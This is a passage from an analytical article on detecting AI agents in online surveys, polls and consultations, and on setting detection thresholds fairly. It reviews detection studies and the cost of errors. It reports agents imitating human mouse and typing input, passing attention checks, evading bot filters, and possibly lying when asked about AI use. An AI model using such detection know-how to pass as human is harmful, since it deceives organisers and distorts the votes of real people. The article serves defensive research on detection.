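They also found that the detector flagged shorter posts more often, which is a concern for online discussions. Many detectors have a recommended minimum length. Turnitin, which sells one, suggests at least 300 words. It has reported that its detector's errors differ significantly between native and non-native writers only below that length. Participants in a group discussion often write much less. The students in the Thanksgiving threads wrote about 50 words each, and about one in ten teammates in the groups of three wrote fewer than 67. The classifier for those groups worked well on such short texts, but Yan and colleagues did not report whether it made more errors with second-language speakers.

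Even a classifier that correctly recognised AI wording would exclude people who ask an AI assistant to translate or polish their own opinions.

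## Telling AI participants from people by mouse, typing and timing

An AI agent that invents an opinion may submit text very similar to that of a person who uses an AI assistant to polish their own opinion, but the two usually enter it differently. The person moves a mouse and presses keys, while the agent sends commands to a browser. Any organiser who runs a web page can record the difference. Most of the evidence on how well this method detects agents comes from online surveys that pay people to take part.

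### What a web page can record

A web page can run a program in each visitor's browser that logs the exact time of events such as cursor movements, clicks, scrolling, pasting, switching to another tab, and the press and release of each key. The organiser can use this log to calculate features such as how long a participant holds down each key or how sharply the cursor's path curves. The page can also read details of the device, such as its screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. Together these details form a browser fingerprint, which may be distinctive enough to recognise a particular computer.

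AI agents leave different traces from people because no hand is moving. A language model reads the page, as code or as a screenshot, and chooses the next action, such as clicking a button. Automation software then carries out the action and may generate only the events that the page needs to respond. People's cursors, by contrast, curve towards a target and often overshoot it and then turn back, according to *AI-Agent Detection in Survey Research*, a report by CloudResearch, which recruits survey participants and sells fraud detection.

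### Seven agents and 56 students

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven AI agents with 56 students on a purpose-built website. The tasks were booking a flight, shopping and replying in a forum. Each agent completed about 1,000 sessions, and the students completed 546 in total.

All of the agents jumped the cursor straight to each target and clicked, without moving it continuously. They also scrolled in jumps and entered text in ways that almost no person could match.

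| Agent | How it entered text | Average time holding a key | Average gap before the next key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | key by key | 10.2 ms | 5.3 ms |
| Skyvern | key by key, but only the last 20 characters of longer texts | 11.3 ms | 9.5 ms |
| Manus | key by key | 52.9 ms | 1.4 ms |
| Claude for Chrome | filled the field directly, and typed only when told to | under 1 ms | under 1 ms |
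| ChatGPT Agent, Atlas, Comet | pasted | – | – |

At these speeds, even Manus would enter about 18 characters a second, more than twice as many as a person typing 100 words a minute. The students' timing was also far more variable than the agents', and they often pressed one key before releasing the previous one. Device details were sometimes inconsistent too. For example, ChatGPT Agent occasionally reported running on a Mac but pasted with Ctrl+V instead of the Mac shortcut, Cmd+V.

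The researchers trained classifiers to sort sessions into eight classes, one for each agent and one for people. The table gives the classifiers' F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Features used | Same tasks as in training | A task left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Browser fingerprint | 0.82 | not tested |
| Behaviour | 0.9994 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

The near-perfect scores come from tests on the same tasks and agents as the training data, and probably on many of the same students. Classifiers that used only behaviour scored much lower on a new task, because a classifier trained on shopping and forum posts has no examples of anyone filling in a flight-booking form. These lower scores may overstate the problem for an organiser, since they also count mistaking one agent for another, which would not affect who gets a vote.

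Adding the browser fingerprint may not solve the problem in real polls, though it seems to in the study. The researchers ran the locally installed agents on a few of their own computers, and the students used their own, so the classifier could have learned to recognise the researchers' computers. In a real poll, an agent running in a participant's browser could have the same fingerprint as that participant. In the study, three of the agents shared a fingerprint when they ran on the same Mac.

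The classifier also needed about three minutes of activity to reach its best performance using behaviour alone. A long consultation form or a discussion would provide that much data, but a one-click poll would not.

Wang and colleagues compared their classifier with Cloudflare's free bot-blocking tool. The tool fully blocked only Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself as a bot, and the other six agents completed their tasks. The comparison favours the researchers' classifier, which was trained on all seven agents, and leaves out Cloudflare's paid products. Still, it shows that an organiser can't rely on a tool that mainly blocks bots that identify themselves.

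None of these agents appeared to be hiding, and Wang and colleagues expect future ones to imitate people better.

### Pasting and switching tabs

Some participants fill in the form themselves but get their answers from a chatbot. Their mouse movements are human, so an organiser has to look for other signs. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave a survey about drones to 250 people on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), two platforms that pay people to answer surveys. The researchers suspected participants of using AI if they copied a passage from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted at least once for every open question, or said that they had used AI.

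The researchers did not treat a single copy or paste as suspicious, because 31% of their participants did this at least once. In a pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have been consulting a chatbot, but others could have been looking up a word or moving their own text.

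Xu and Malkin also tested a simpler rule that flags anyone who leaves the survey's tab at least as many times as there are open questions. It was 79.9% accurate, but its F1 score was only 0.545. The full results can be calculated from these two figures and the number of participants already under suspicion, which was 46 of the 199 in this analysis.

| | Flagged for switching tabs | Not flagged | Total |
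|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected of using AI | 24 | 22 | 46 |
| Not suspected | 18 | 135 | 153 |
| Total | 42 | 157 | 199 |

The rule missed almost half of the suspected AI users, and 18 of the 42 people it flagged were not under suspicion. A rule that flagged nobody would have been 76.9% accurate. The F1 score reflects these errors more clearly than accuracy does because it is calculated without the 135 people the rule correctly did not flag.

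The rule is probably even less accurate than these results suggest. The researchers did not know who had really used AI, so they checked tab switching against their own signs of AI use. One of those signs was pasting text from elsewhere, which normally requires switching tabs.

Clicks and timing were no more useful. Suspected AI users clicked about as often as everyone else. Their median time was about 10 minutes, compared with 6 for the others, although the difference was not statistically significant. Excluding the fastest participants, a common rule in survey research, would therefore have missed most of them.

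In February 2026, Xu and Malkin gave the same survey to three commercial AI agents. Perplexity's agent pasted its answers. Anthropic's Claude entered text without producing paste events or ordinary keyboard events, which is itself suspicious. Google's Gemini refused to take the survey in all 90 attempts. When asked whether they had used AI, the other two agents said yes in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed. This question is easy to add, but it would not catch an agent whose operator had told it to lie.

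### Unusual response times

People's response times can also look suspicious for innocent reasons. *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* (Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 Prolific participants who had taken a Posner cueing task, which measures how quickly people react to a target after a cue directs their attention.

Human response times usually have three properties. A few very slow responses stretch the distribution to one side. Times vary more in conditions where people respond more slowly. Successive times are also related, so slow responses tend to come in runs. Several participants' times lacked some of these properties and resembled those of bots that the researchers had simulated by drawing random times from a bell curve.

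The suspicious signs did not all occur in the same people. Van der Stigchel and colleagues took this as a hint that bots vary in sophistication, but chance could produce the same pattern. If each of three signs appears in 5% of honest people, independently of the others, about 14% of them will show at least one, or five or six people in a group of 39.

In *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* (2026), Chetverikov reanalysed the data, compared them with results from a similar offline task and concluded that the concerns were unfounded. The original analysis had compared participants with an imagined bot without establishing how often real people look like one, so it could not give a false positive rate.

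The Utrecht group agreed in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that its markers were insufficient to show that bots had taken part. Chetverikov had also argued that building a bot for a particular task would cost more than it earned. The group replied with videos in which bots created by prompting alone performed three typical experiments. The videos weaken the cost argument, but they are not evidence that any bots took part in the original study.

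### Training a detector only on people

A detector trained only on people has the same difficulty with unusual participants. *Of Bots and Men*, by Link, Özüdoğru and colleagues, describes a reading experiment in which participants build a sentence by repeatedly choosing which of two words can come next. On average, an AI agent told to behave like a person had similar accuracy and response times to human participants, but its times differed in finer ways. For example, it slowed down more than people do at the end of a sentence.

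The researchers used a one-class support vector machine, an algorithm that learns a boundary around normal human data and flags everything outside it. This method needs no examples of AI agents, so it might catch a kind that nobody has seen before. It caught every agent in the experiment, but its precision was only 0.35, so 65% of the participants it flagged were people.

If a tenth of participants were agents, a classifier that caught them all with a precision of 0.35 would also wrongly flag about 21% of the people. The survey firm SSRS runs a similar risk when it compares volunteers with its panel.

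Link and colleagues then added a second classifier trained on examples of both people and agents. Together the two classifiers made no errors. When the researchers told the agent to imitate people on every measure they used, the classifiers caught 90% of agents and still flagged no people. The second classifier removed the false positives, but training it required examples of the agents, which an organiser facing an unknown attacker would not have.

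### The dispute over AI agents in surveys

Survey researchers have traditionally looked for bad data in the answers themselves. They use attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular option, to catch people who are not reading. Westwood built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of such checks (*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, 2025). When a question asked people to type one number and language models to type another, the agent always typed the number meant for people. 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* reports Westwood's estimate that 10 to 52 false responses would have been enough to flip seven national polls.

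Westwood also designed the agent to imitate human mouse movements and typing, but the 99.8% figure concerns its answers. The figure does not measure whether a detector trained on that behaviour would catch the agent.

Attention checks can make a sample worse. In CloudResearch's test, 8.4% of AI agents failed at least one of four checks, compared with 11.6% of people, so excluding everyone who failed would have slightly increased the agents' share of the sample.

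Questions that target weaknesses in AI vision work better for now. *Brief Commentary* describes "cognitive traps", which are easy for people but hard for models that read images. The traps caught 97.1% of 526 agents and flagged 4.1% of 1,007 people, while ordinary attention checks caught 2.3% of the agents. The traps may stop working as models improve at this.

Critics accept that an agent can complete a survey but dispute what this implies about real survey data. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish a person who gets help from a chatbot, an agent that completes a survey after someone gives it a link, and an agent that operates an account on a survey platform by itself. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second. On a platform such as Prolific, an agent would also need a credible account history and have to get past device checks and searches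 for coordinated activity.

This is a fair objection to treating Westwood's pass rate as an estimate of contamination, but the reply gives no alternative estimate. The reply is also less reassuring for an open consultation than for a managed survey panel. The organisers of the British smokefree consultation, for example, could hardly check years of account history if participants did not need an account.

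*PNAS*, the journal that published Westwood's article, rejected the reply in May 2026. One of the critics, Andrew Gordon, works for Prolific, and Rothschild used to advise it. The critics complain that Westwood has withheld the agent's code, and Westwood objects that Prolific has not let outside researchers examine its detector.

### How many survey participants are AI agents

In the preprint *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) developed tests that could separate verified people from three AI agents, then used the tests in surveys on seven platforms. They report that between 6% and 41% of participants failed, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

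*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study led by Gordon and funded by Prolific, recruited 5,200 people in 13 samples from 10 platforms. It looked for agents mainly with an automated check of each participant's computing environment. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the check flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses in 12 of the samples, which it describes as coming from 12 companies. The study flagged about 16% of the 400 responses in the thirteenth sample, which came from MTurk.

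| Study | Sample | Reason for flagging | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | seven platforms | failed tests for AI | 6% to 41% |
| Zhang and colleagues | people tested in person | failed the same tests | 2.4% |
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* | 12 samples, excluding MTurk | signs of an AI agent | under 1% |
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* | MTurk | signs of an AI agent | about 16% |
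| Xu and Malkin | 50 people on Prolific | pasted text or reported using AI | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | 49 people on MTurk | pasted text or reported using AI | 83.7% |

The explanation lies partly in who took part. MTurk has a long history of poor data, and one bad platform can account for the high end of a range such as 6% to 41%. The Prolific-funded study also recruited people with high approval ratings, whose earlier answers the platforms had considered reliable.

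The methods also flag different things. Xu and Malkin counted people who appeared to use a chatbot and found no sign of autonomous agents in their mid-2025 data. A check for automated software could pass all of those people. This may be why MTurk's figure is about 84% in one study and 16% in another.

The tests also differ in their false positive rates. If people online fail as often as people tested in person, Zhang and colleagues' tests would flag 2.4% of participants on a platform with no AI agents. That is more than the Prolific-funded study flagged in its 12 cleaner samples. The false positive rate could be higher online, where people are more easily distracted. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an earlier study that treated failed attention checks as evidence of bots, although people fail such checks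 at similar rates. A corrected estimate would also have to account for agents the test misses.

The main uncertainty in the Prolific-funded study is how many agents its check missed. The check flagged under 1% of the sample, so it can't have wrongly flagged more than that. In a pilot, the check caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. But those 125 came from only five agents, one of them built by Prolific, so we can't infer from the pilot how many unfamiliar agents the check would miss.

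Some of the responses it did flag may not have come from language models. Gordon told Retraction Watch that these responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, like those of old scripted bots. By contrast, three AI chatbots that took the same survey outperformed people on nearly all measures of quality. Scripted responses are still inauthentic, but they are much easier to catch by their answers than language models' responses are.

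*From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026), a commentary on the study by Zhang and colleagues, treats AI agents as an existing problem and attributes them to participants trying to earn a few dollars. Paid surveys do give people this reason to automate their answers, although failing a test does not show a participant's motive. In an unpaid poll or consultation, the main reason would be to influence the result. Someone with that aim might send no agents to most votes and thousands to one that matters, so the share of agents in paid surveys is a poor guide to the share in a contested vote.

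These estimates may also become outdated quickly. Robinson reports in *The Bots Have Arrived* that CloudResearch, which sells protection against autonomous agents, found none on its platforms when it first looked but has since detected some that it is confident were real.

### Tests by companies that sell detectors

CloudResearch reported in December 2025 that its detector caught 100% of more than 500 surveys completed by AI agents and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of a similar number completed by people. The company says the system judged the responses without knowing which were human. It also says it classified participants with a logistic regression, but does not mention testing the model on separate responses from those used to fit it. If it used the same responses for both, the result would overstate how well the detector works on new participants.

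Another company, Roundtable, tested several detectors in *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* but did not measure how often the detectors flagged people, so one that blocked everyone would score perfectly. Roundtable acknowledges this gap and notes that it used agents in their default configurations, without trying to make them evade detection.

An independent contest could provide better evidence. In May 2026, CloudResearch's *The Bot Olympics* announced a $50,000 prize for building an AI agent that the company's detectors would miss. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) would mix 500 verified people with 500 AI responses, keep their identities secret and publish both error rates. In a July presentation for CloudResearch, also titled *The Bot Olympics*, Paris (2026) says that the scoring gives equal weight to catching agents and not flagging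 people, and that other companies can enter their detectors.

CloudResearch argues that an unclaimed prize would be strong evidence that undetectable survey fraud does not yet exist, but that depends on who enters. Someone who already profits from an undetectable agent would have good reason not to reveal it, and an intelligence service would be unlikely to reveal one for 50,000 dollars. The two published error rates would be more informative than whether anyone wins the prize.

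The company expected results from the first round within weeks of the May announcement. Its July presentation still listed that round as under way, and neither CloudResearch nor MIT appears to have published an outcome by early December 2026.

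## Setting the threshold when the two errors cost different amounts

CloudResearch's prize contest gives equal weight to catching agents and not flagging people, but an organiser may have good reason to care more about one. Most classifiers give each participant a suspicion score, and moving the threshold for flagging reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. The best threshold depends on how much harm each error does in the particular vote.

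A town council consulting residents on a new cycle lane might count a false positive (excluding a real person) as nine times as bad as a false negative (admitting an AI agent). The result is advisory and staff read the reasons people give, so one fake response does little harm, but a resident shut out of a decision about their own street has a serious complaint. A foundation that automatically pays a grant to the winner of an online vote might instead count a false negative as four times as bad as a false positive.

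Each hypothetical vote in the table has 10,000 participants, 1,000 of them inauthentic, and a classifier about as good as the one Yan and colleagues tested on group chats. As before, suspicion is assumed to follow bell curves of equal width. The less serious error in each vote counts as 1 point.

| Threshold | People wrongly excluded | Inauthentic participants missed | Total cost to the council | Total cost to the foundation |
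|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| High | 14 | 486 | 612 | 1,958 |
| Low | 345 | 109 | 3,214 | 781 |

The low threshold is the best of these options for the foundation, but for the council it is three times as costly as not screening at all.

### The cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that a participant is inauthentic, *c*<sub>1</sub> the cost of a false positive and *c*<sub>2</sub> the cost of a false negative. Excluding the participant is a mistake only if they are authentic, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*c*<sub>1</sub>. Keeping them is a mistake only if they are inauthentic, so the expected cost is *pc*<sub>2</sub>. Exclusion is the cheaper choice when

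*pc*<sub>2</sub> > (1 − *p*)*c*<sub>1</sub>, which simplifies to *p* > *c*<sub>1</sub> / (*c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub>)

The council should therefore exclude a participant only if the probability that they are a bot is above 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, and the foundation should do so above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. These are the high and low thresholds in the table. A voter with a 78% probability of being a bot would keep their vote in the council's consultation but lose it in the foundation's grant vote.

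The rule applies the general principle, from *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), of choosing the classification with the lowest expected cost. The rule assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. Only the ratio of the two error costs matters, so an organiser needs to decide how many missed fakes would be as bad as one wrongful exclusion, but doesn't need to put a price on a lost vote.

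If false positives are much worse than missed detections, a classifier may be useless. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) tried the rule on software that flags malicious edits, weighting false positives between 1 and 50 times as heavily as missed vandalism. Above a ratio of 30, the best threshold on test data was 100%, so the software could no longer usefully separate vandalism from other edits.

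The rule also needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 90% of participants given a 90% probability of being inauthentic really are. *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that a score that only ranks cases from least to most suspicious is not enough. Researchers have often used scores without this guarantee. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) examined Botometer, which rated how bot-like Twitter accounts were from 0 to 1. One team had counted accounts above 0.43 as bots, and another had used 0.76. Botometer's website advised against setting an arbitrary threshold. The tool also separated bots from American politicians much better than from German ones, so the same threshold could produce different error rates in different groups.

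An organiser without calibrated probabilities can try many thresholds on cases with known answers and keep the one with the lowest total cost. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes this method. The test cases need a realistic proportion of AI agents, or the total will give too much weight to one of the errors.

The rule also counts every missed fake as equally harmful, but in a majority vote, false votes may do no harm until there are enough to change the winner.

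### What a flag means at different base rates

Many detectors give only a yes-or-no flag. To apply the cost rule, the organiser then has to work out how likely a flagged participant is to be inauthentic. Bayes' rule gives

P(inauthentic | flagged) = *sb* / [*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

where *b* is the base rate, *s* is the share of inauthentic participants that the detector flags, and *f* is the share of authentic participants that it flags. Suppose that *s* is 95% and *f* is 2.4%, the rate at which people tested in person failed Zhang and colleagues' checks for AI. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 participants. The highest base rate matches the share of bot responses in the British smokefree consultation.

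| Base rate | Inauthentic participants flagged | People flagged | Flags that are correct | Inauthentic share of those not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 238 | 29% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 950 | 216 | 81% | 0.6% |
| 76% | 7,220 | 58 | 99% | 14% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. When only 1% of participants are inauthentic, most of those flagged are real people because real people far outnumber fakes. When 76% are inauthentic, nearly every flag is correct, but the fakes the detector misses still make up 14% of the remaining votes.

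A flag multiplies the odds that a participant is inauthentic by *s*/*f*, or about 40. The council needs odds of 9 to 1 before it excludes anyone, so it should act on a flag alone only if the base rate is above about 19%. The foundation needs odds of only 1 to 4, so it can act on a flag alone if the base rate is above about 0.6%.

Published test results can hide this effect because researchers often test detectors on samples with a far higher share of bots than the real population. In Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's data, 40% of accounts were bots. When they resampled the data to 15% bots, their estimate for Twitter as a whole, the area under the ROC curve stayed at 0.85. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of flags that are correct across possible thresholds, fell from 0.77 to 0.50.

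### Estimating the base rate from the flags

An organiser needs the base rate to interpret the flags but usually has only the flags from which to estimate it. The share of participants flagged, *q*, is not the base rate, because it includes people flagged by mistake and leaves out fakes that the detector missed:

*q* = *sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)

Solving for the base rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), a paper on testing for disease:

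*b* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose the same detector flags 600 of 10,000 participants. The estimated base rate is (0.06 − 0.024) / (0.95 − 0.024), or 3.9%. This means about 389 participants are AI agents, and the detector caught about 369 of them. The other 231 or so flagged participants are people. The correction estimates how many flagged participants are people but can't identify which ones.

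If fewer than 2.4% of participants are flagged, the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) set negative estimates to zero when it used the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar points. Its classifier had wrongly matched 3 of 94 test pairs. With so small a sample, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, so the researchers repeated the calculation 10,000 times with slightly different error rates to see how much the estimate varied.

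This uncertainty also affects the poll's estimated base rate. If the detector wrongly flags 4% of people instead of 2.4%, the estimate falls from 3.9% to 2.2%. If it catches only half of the inauthentic participants because their operator has learned to evade it, the estimate rises to 7.6%.

Pinterest uses the correction to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, in which a language model labels a daily sample of posts. If 0.1% of what users see breaks a rule and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the flagged content does not break the rule, though this content is often borderline. The team generally leaves its figures uncorrected until the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of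 the measured share. In the poll above, the false positive rate is two fifths of the measured share, so the correction is clearly necessary.

Pinterest can also keep measuring its model's error rates on the content it screens, because its experts can look at a sample of posts and decide whether each one breaks the written policy. The organiser of a vote can't do this, because nobody can tell by looking at a vote whether it was sincere. Organisers have to use error rates from tests on known people and known agents, who may differ from those in the poll.

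### What each error costs, and who bears it

| Error | Cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | Vote or opinion does not count | The excluded person |
| False positive | Stigma of being treated as a bot or a fraud | The excluded person |
| False positive | Unpaid work to get reinstated | The excluded person |
| False positive | Less trust in the procedure | The organiser and future participants |
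| False negative | An operator influences or decides the result | Everyone the decision affects |

PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, reported that the social network X suspended many accounts in March 2026 for "inauthentic behaviors". Many owners insisted that they had done little more than like or repost. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, later said that a faulty spam filter had wrongly flagged some accounts for about 12 hours and that the company had reinstated 99% of those affected. Such an error is usually an inconvenience, but in the last 12 hours of a vote it could have kept those users from voting.

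A false positive harms one person, who will probably notice it, while the harm of a false negative is spread across everyone affected, who may never learn that it occurred. Complaints will therefore tend to make an organiser more lenient, even when the vote is at serious risk. If people have no way to complain, the organiser may hardly notice the false positives either, and stricter screening will seem harmless.

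### Vox populi and precaution

Jahn and colleagues name two conflicting aims. Vox populi, Latin for "the voice of the people", means keeping as many authentic voters as possible, and precaution means removing as many inauthentic ones as possible. Excluding no one would best serve the first aim, while excluding everyone would best serve the second.

The researchers favour precaution. Their main goal is to judge the quality of posts correctly, and they describe their approach as "ends-justify-the-means reasoning". In their simulation, inauthentic voters could quickly make the majority's judgments unreliable, whereas 25 authentic voters were enough to make them nearly perfect. Excluding some honest voters from a large group therefore hardly affects the result.

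Their rule of requiring four "authentic" labels out of five reflects this preference. If the share of "inauthentic" labels were a calibrated probability, the threshold would lie between 20% and 40%. By the cost rule, that treats a false negative as 1.5 to 4 times as bad as a false positive. A simple majority would treat the two errors as about equally bad, and the stricter 19-of-20 rule the researchers mention would treat a false negative as 9 to 19 times as bad. The share is not a calibrated probability, so these ratios only illustrate how much precaution each rule involves.

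The argument is persuasive for questions with a correct answer and plenty of authentic voters. It is weaker when the inauthentic block is small. If authentic voters choose correctly 80% of the time on average, 100 of them can usually outvote a block of up to about 50, so excluding more authentic voters to catch the last few inauthentic ones would gain little. And if residents are voting on what they want, the remaining voters cannot make up for those excluded, because nobody else's vote expresses the excluded residents' preferences.

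### Whether a right to be heard can have a price

One objection is that the costs of the two errors shouldn't be compared at all. If residents have a right to be heard on decisions that affect them, that right doesn't depend on whether their votes make the result more accurate. A council could not turn a resident away from a public meeting because the discussion would go just as well without them. By the same reasoning, it can't exclude real people online to improve the count. In the cost rule, an absolute right makes *c*<sub>1</sub> infinite, so the threshold becomes 100% and the organiser may exclude only participants who are certainly inauthentic.

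False votes also reduce real people's say, which weakens this position. If 100 false votes are added to 900 from residents, each resident's share of the total falls from 1/900 to 1/1,000, and if the false votes all favour one side, they can cancel out the votes of 100 residents on the other. Someone who values an equal voice therefore also has a reason to screen. A defender of the right might reply that the organiser is directly responsible for excluding a resident but not for what an operator does. That reply is less convincing if the organiser knew about the manipulation and could have prevented it.

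One compromise is to cap the false positive rate, however much accuracy a lower threshold would gain. With the classifier from the opening example, the organiser could still catch about 46% of inauthentic participants under a cap of 0.1%. The few people wrongly excluded would have the same complaint as before, but it would be easier to answer if they could respond before the count.

The objection is also stronger when losing a vote matters more. Jahn and colleagues designed their method for reactions to social media posts, where a lost vote usually matters little, but a resident excluded from a public consultation loses much more.

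### Notice, appeals and human review

An appeal reduces the cost of a false positive if it restores the person's vote in time. Suppose the council tells everyone it excludes, and four in five of the people wrongly excluded successfully appeal before the count. If the time and annoyance of appealing count as 1 point for each person, the cost of a false positive falls from 9 to 0.2 × 9 + 1, or 2.8, and the council's threshold falls from 90% to 74%. But if only one appeal in ten succeeds, the cost is 0.9 × 9 + 1, or 9.1, slightly more than the 9 without appeals.

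Reports about large platforms suggest that the less favourable case is realistic. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta's automated moderation was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that often the only way to appeal was through more AI. AARP, an American organisation for older people, describes an Instagram appeal that was denied by email within minutes. Users of X told PiunikaWeb of almost instant automated rejections, and one said that an account with 249,000 followers had been locked for over four months. These are individual complaints, so they do not show how often appeals fail, but a four-month wait would be far too long for a poll that closes in two weeks.

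An appeals system that uses the same evidence as the classifier will tend to repeat the classifier's mistakes. X reinstated most of the wrongly flagged accounts after it found the fault in its filter, which was more effective than deciding each case separately. An organiser can look for such faults by watching for sudden jumps in the share of participants flagged. Similarly, when Pinterest's measurements change unexpectedly, its system relabels the same content and sends the posts with the most influence on the estimate to human experts.

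Human review works less well for judging authenticity. Participants in Yan and colleagues' study could barely tell AI teammates from human ones, and a reviewer who only reads the same messages would probably do little better. People in the Turing Hotel experiment could question the other participants, and they were able to tell AI from humans to some extent. A reviewer should therefore be able to contact the participant or see evidence that the classifier did not use.

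Telling participants that they have been excluded also shows an operator of AI agents which accounts the classifier caught, so the operator can adjust the others. Sending the notices only after voting closes would limit this during the current vote, but the organiser would then have to leave time for appeals before announcing the result.

### A second check for flagged people

An organiser can ask flagged participants for further evidence instead of excluding them immediately. Reddit announced such a policy in March 2026. According to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*, most users will never receive a request, but accounts that show signs of automation may have to verify themselves and face restrictions if they fail. The initial options include Apple's Face ID and passkeys (login credentials that users unlock on their own devices).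 X followed in October with a "liveness check" for accounts that show "unusual or automated-looking activity", in the words of its announcement quoted in MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026). Hutchinson (2026) writes in *X adds liveness check to counter bots* that the check tests whether a human runs the account.

A good second check can greatly reduce false positives when inauthentic participants are rare. At a base rate of 1%, the detector described above flags 238 people and 95 inauthentic participants. Suppose 98% of these people pass the second check but only 10% of the inauthentic participants do, and that within each group the chance of passing doesn't depend on why the detector flagged them. The organiser then excludes about 5 people and 86 inauthentic participants. The share of exclusions that are correct rises from 29% to about 95%.

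Much of this benefit disappears if people ignore the request. If one in five of the flagged people never responds, 48 lose their votes and about 4 more fail the check, so only about 62% of exclusions are correct. A platform can restrict an account and wait for its owner to return, but a person who spent two minutes on a poll may never see the message. An organiser could reduce this problem by running the check while the participant is still on the page.

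Like other tests for automation, these checks would pass people paid to vote a certain way. A person who runs several accounts might also complete the check for each one. But a disabled person who votes through a declared AI assistant could lose their vote if they cannot complete the check unaided.

### Proof-of-personhood credentials

A proof-of-personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person, and stricter versions also show that the holder has not already registered under another name. Issuers may check a government document, scan a face or iris, or require people to attend an event in person. Some designs let holders vote without revealing their identity. An operator who wants 100 votes would need the credentials of 100 people, which makes a large block of votes much more expensive. The credentials do not stop holders from selling their votes or handing their credentials to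 an AI agent.

A credential also excludes people who cannot get one. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) notes that people without government identification cannot verify themselves with ID.me, an American service that asks for a photo of that identification. Japan's My Number card often requires visits to an office and uses four passwords, which can be reset only at a government office. Many people entitled to a credential may decide that one online vote is not worth the trouble.

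Officials sometimes reject valid documents. In *Data Patching* (2026), a woman described bringing her national identity card and proof of inheritance and ownership to a land office, which refused to process her case without a man. A passport office did not accept another participant's valid records as enough proof because the participant lived near an international border. One widow spent more than two years proving to an insurance company that her husband had died.

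The same problem can discourage people from voting at all. In *Redistributing Harm* (2026), a study of transgender people and identity documents in India, participants whose documents no longer matched their appearance said they were afraid to vote. An online personhood credential based on the same documents would have the same problems, although none of these cases involved one.

Eligible people who lack the credential lose their votes, just as they would through a false positive, even though no classifier has judged them inauthentic. If 5% of eligible people lack the credential, requiring it excludes about twice as many of them as a detector with a false positive rate of 2.4%. The requirement also excludes the same people from every vote, whereas a detector's mistakes may affect different people each time.

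Asking only flagged participants for a credential would exclude fewer people. If being flagged were unrelated to lacking a credential, 0.12% of people would lose their votes. The figure would be higher if people without credentials were flagged more often, for example because recent migrants are more likely both to write in a second language and to lack local documents.

Privacy also affects how much harm the checks do, because some people will not take part if they must give the organiser their identity. Reddit prefers outside services that would confirm a person is behind an account without giving Reddit their real identity or giving the service their Reddit username, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*. The options it was considering included biometric checks, government identification and passkeys. Offering several options helps people who lack one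 kind of proof, but an AI agent's operator needs to defeat only the weakest option.

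## How classification errors change the group's decision

Whichever checks an organiser uses, some real people will lose their votes and some false votes will stay in the count. Whether these errors change the result depends on how many real and false votes remain and how far ahead the correct answer was among real people.

Let *a* be the false positive rate and *b* the false negative rate. Screening then leaves *A*(1 − *a*) of the *A* authentic voters and *Mb* of the *M* coordinated accounts. As before, the correct answer's lead among the authentic voters has to be larger than the block, so the majority can be expected to be right only if

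*A*(1 − *a*)(2*p* − 1) > *Mb*

where *p* is the authentic voters' competence.

### When screening helps

Before screening, there are *M*/*A* inauthentic voters for every authentic one. Afterwards there are *Mb*/[*A*(1 − *a*)]. The second ratio is smaller only if *b* < 1 − *a*, or

*a* + *b* < 1

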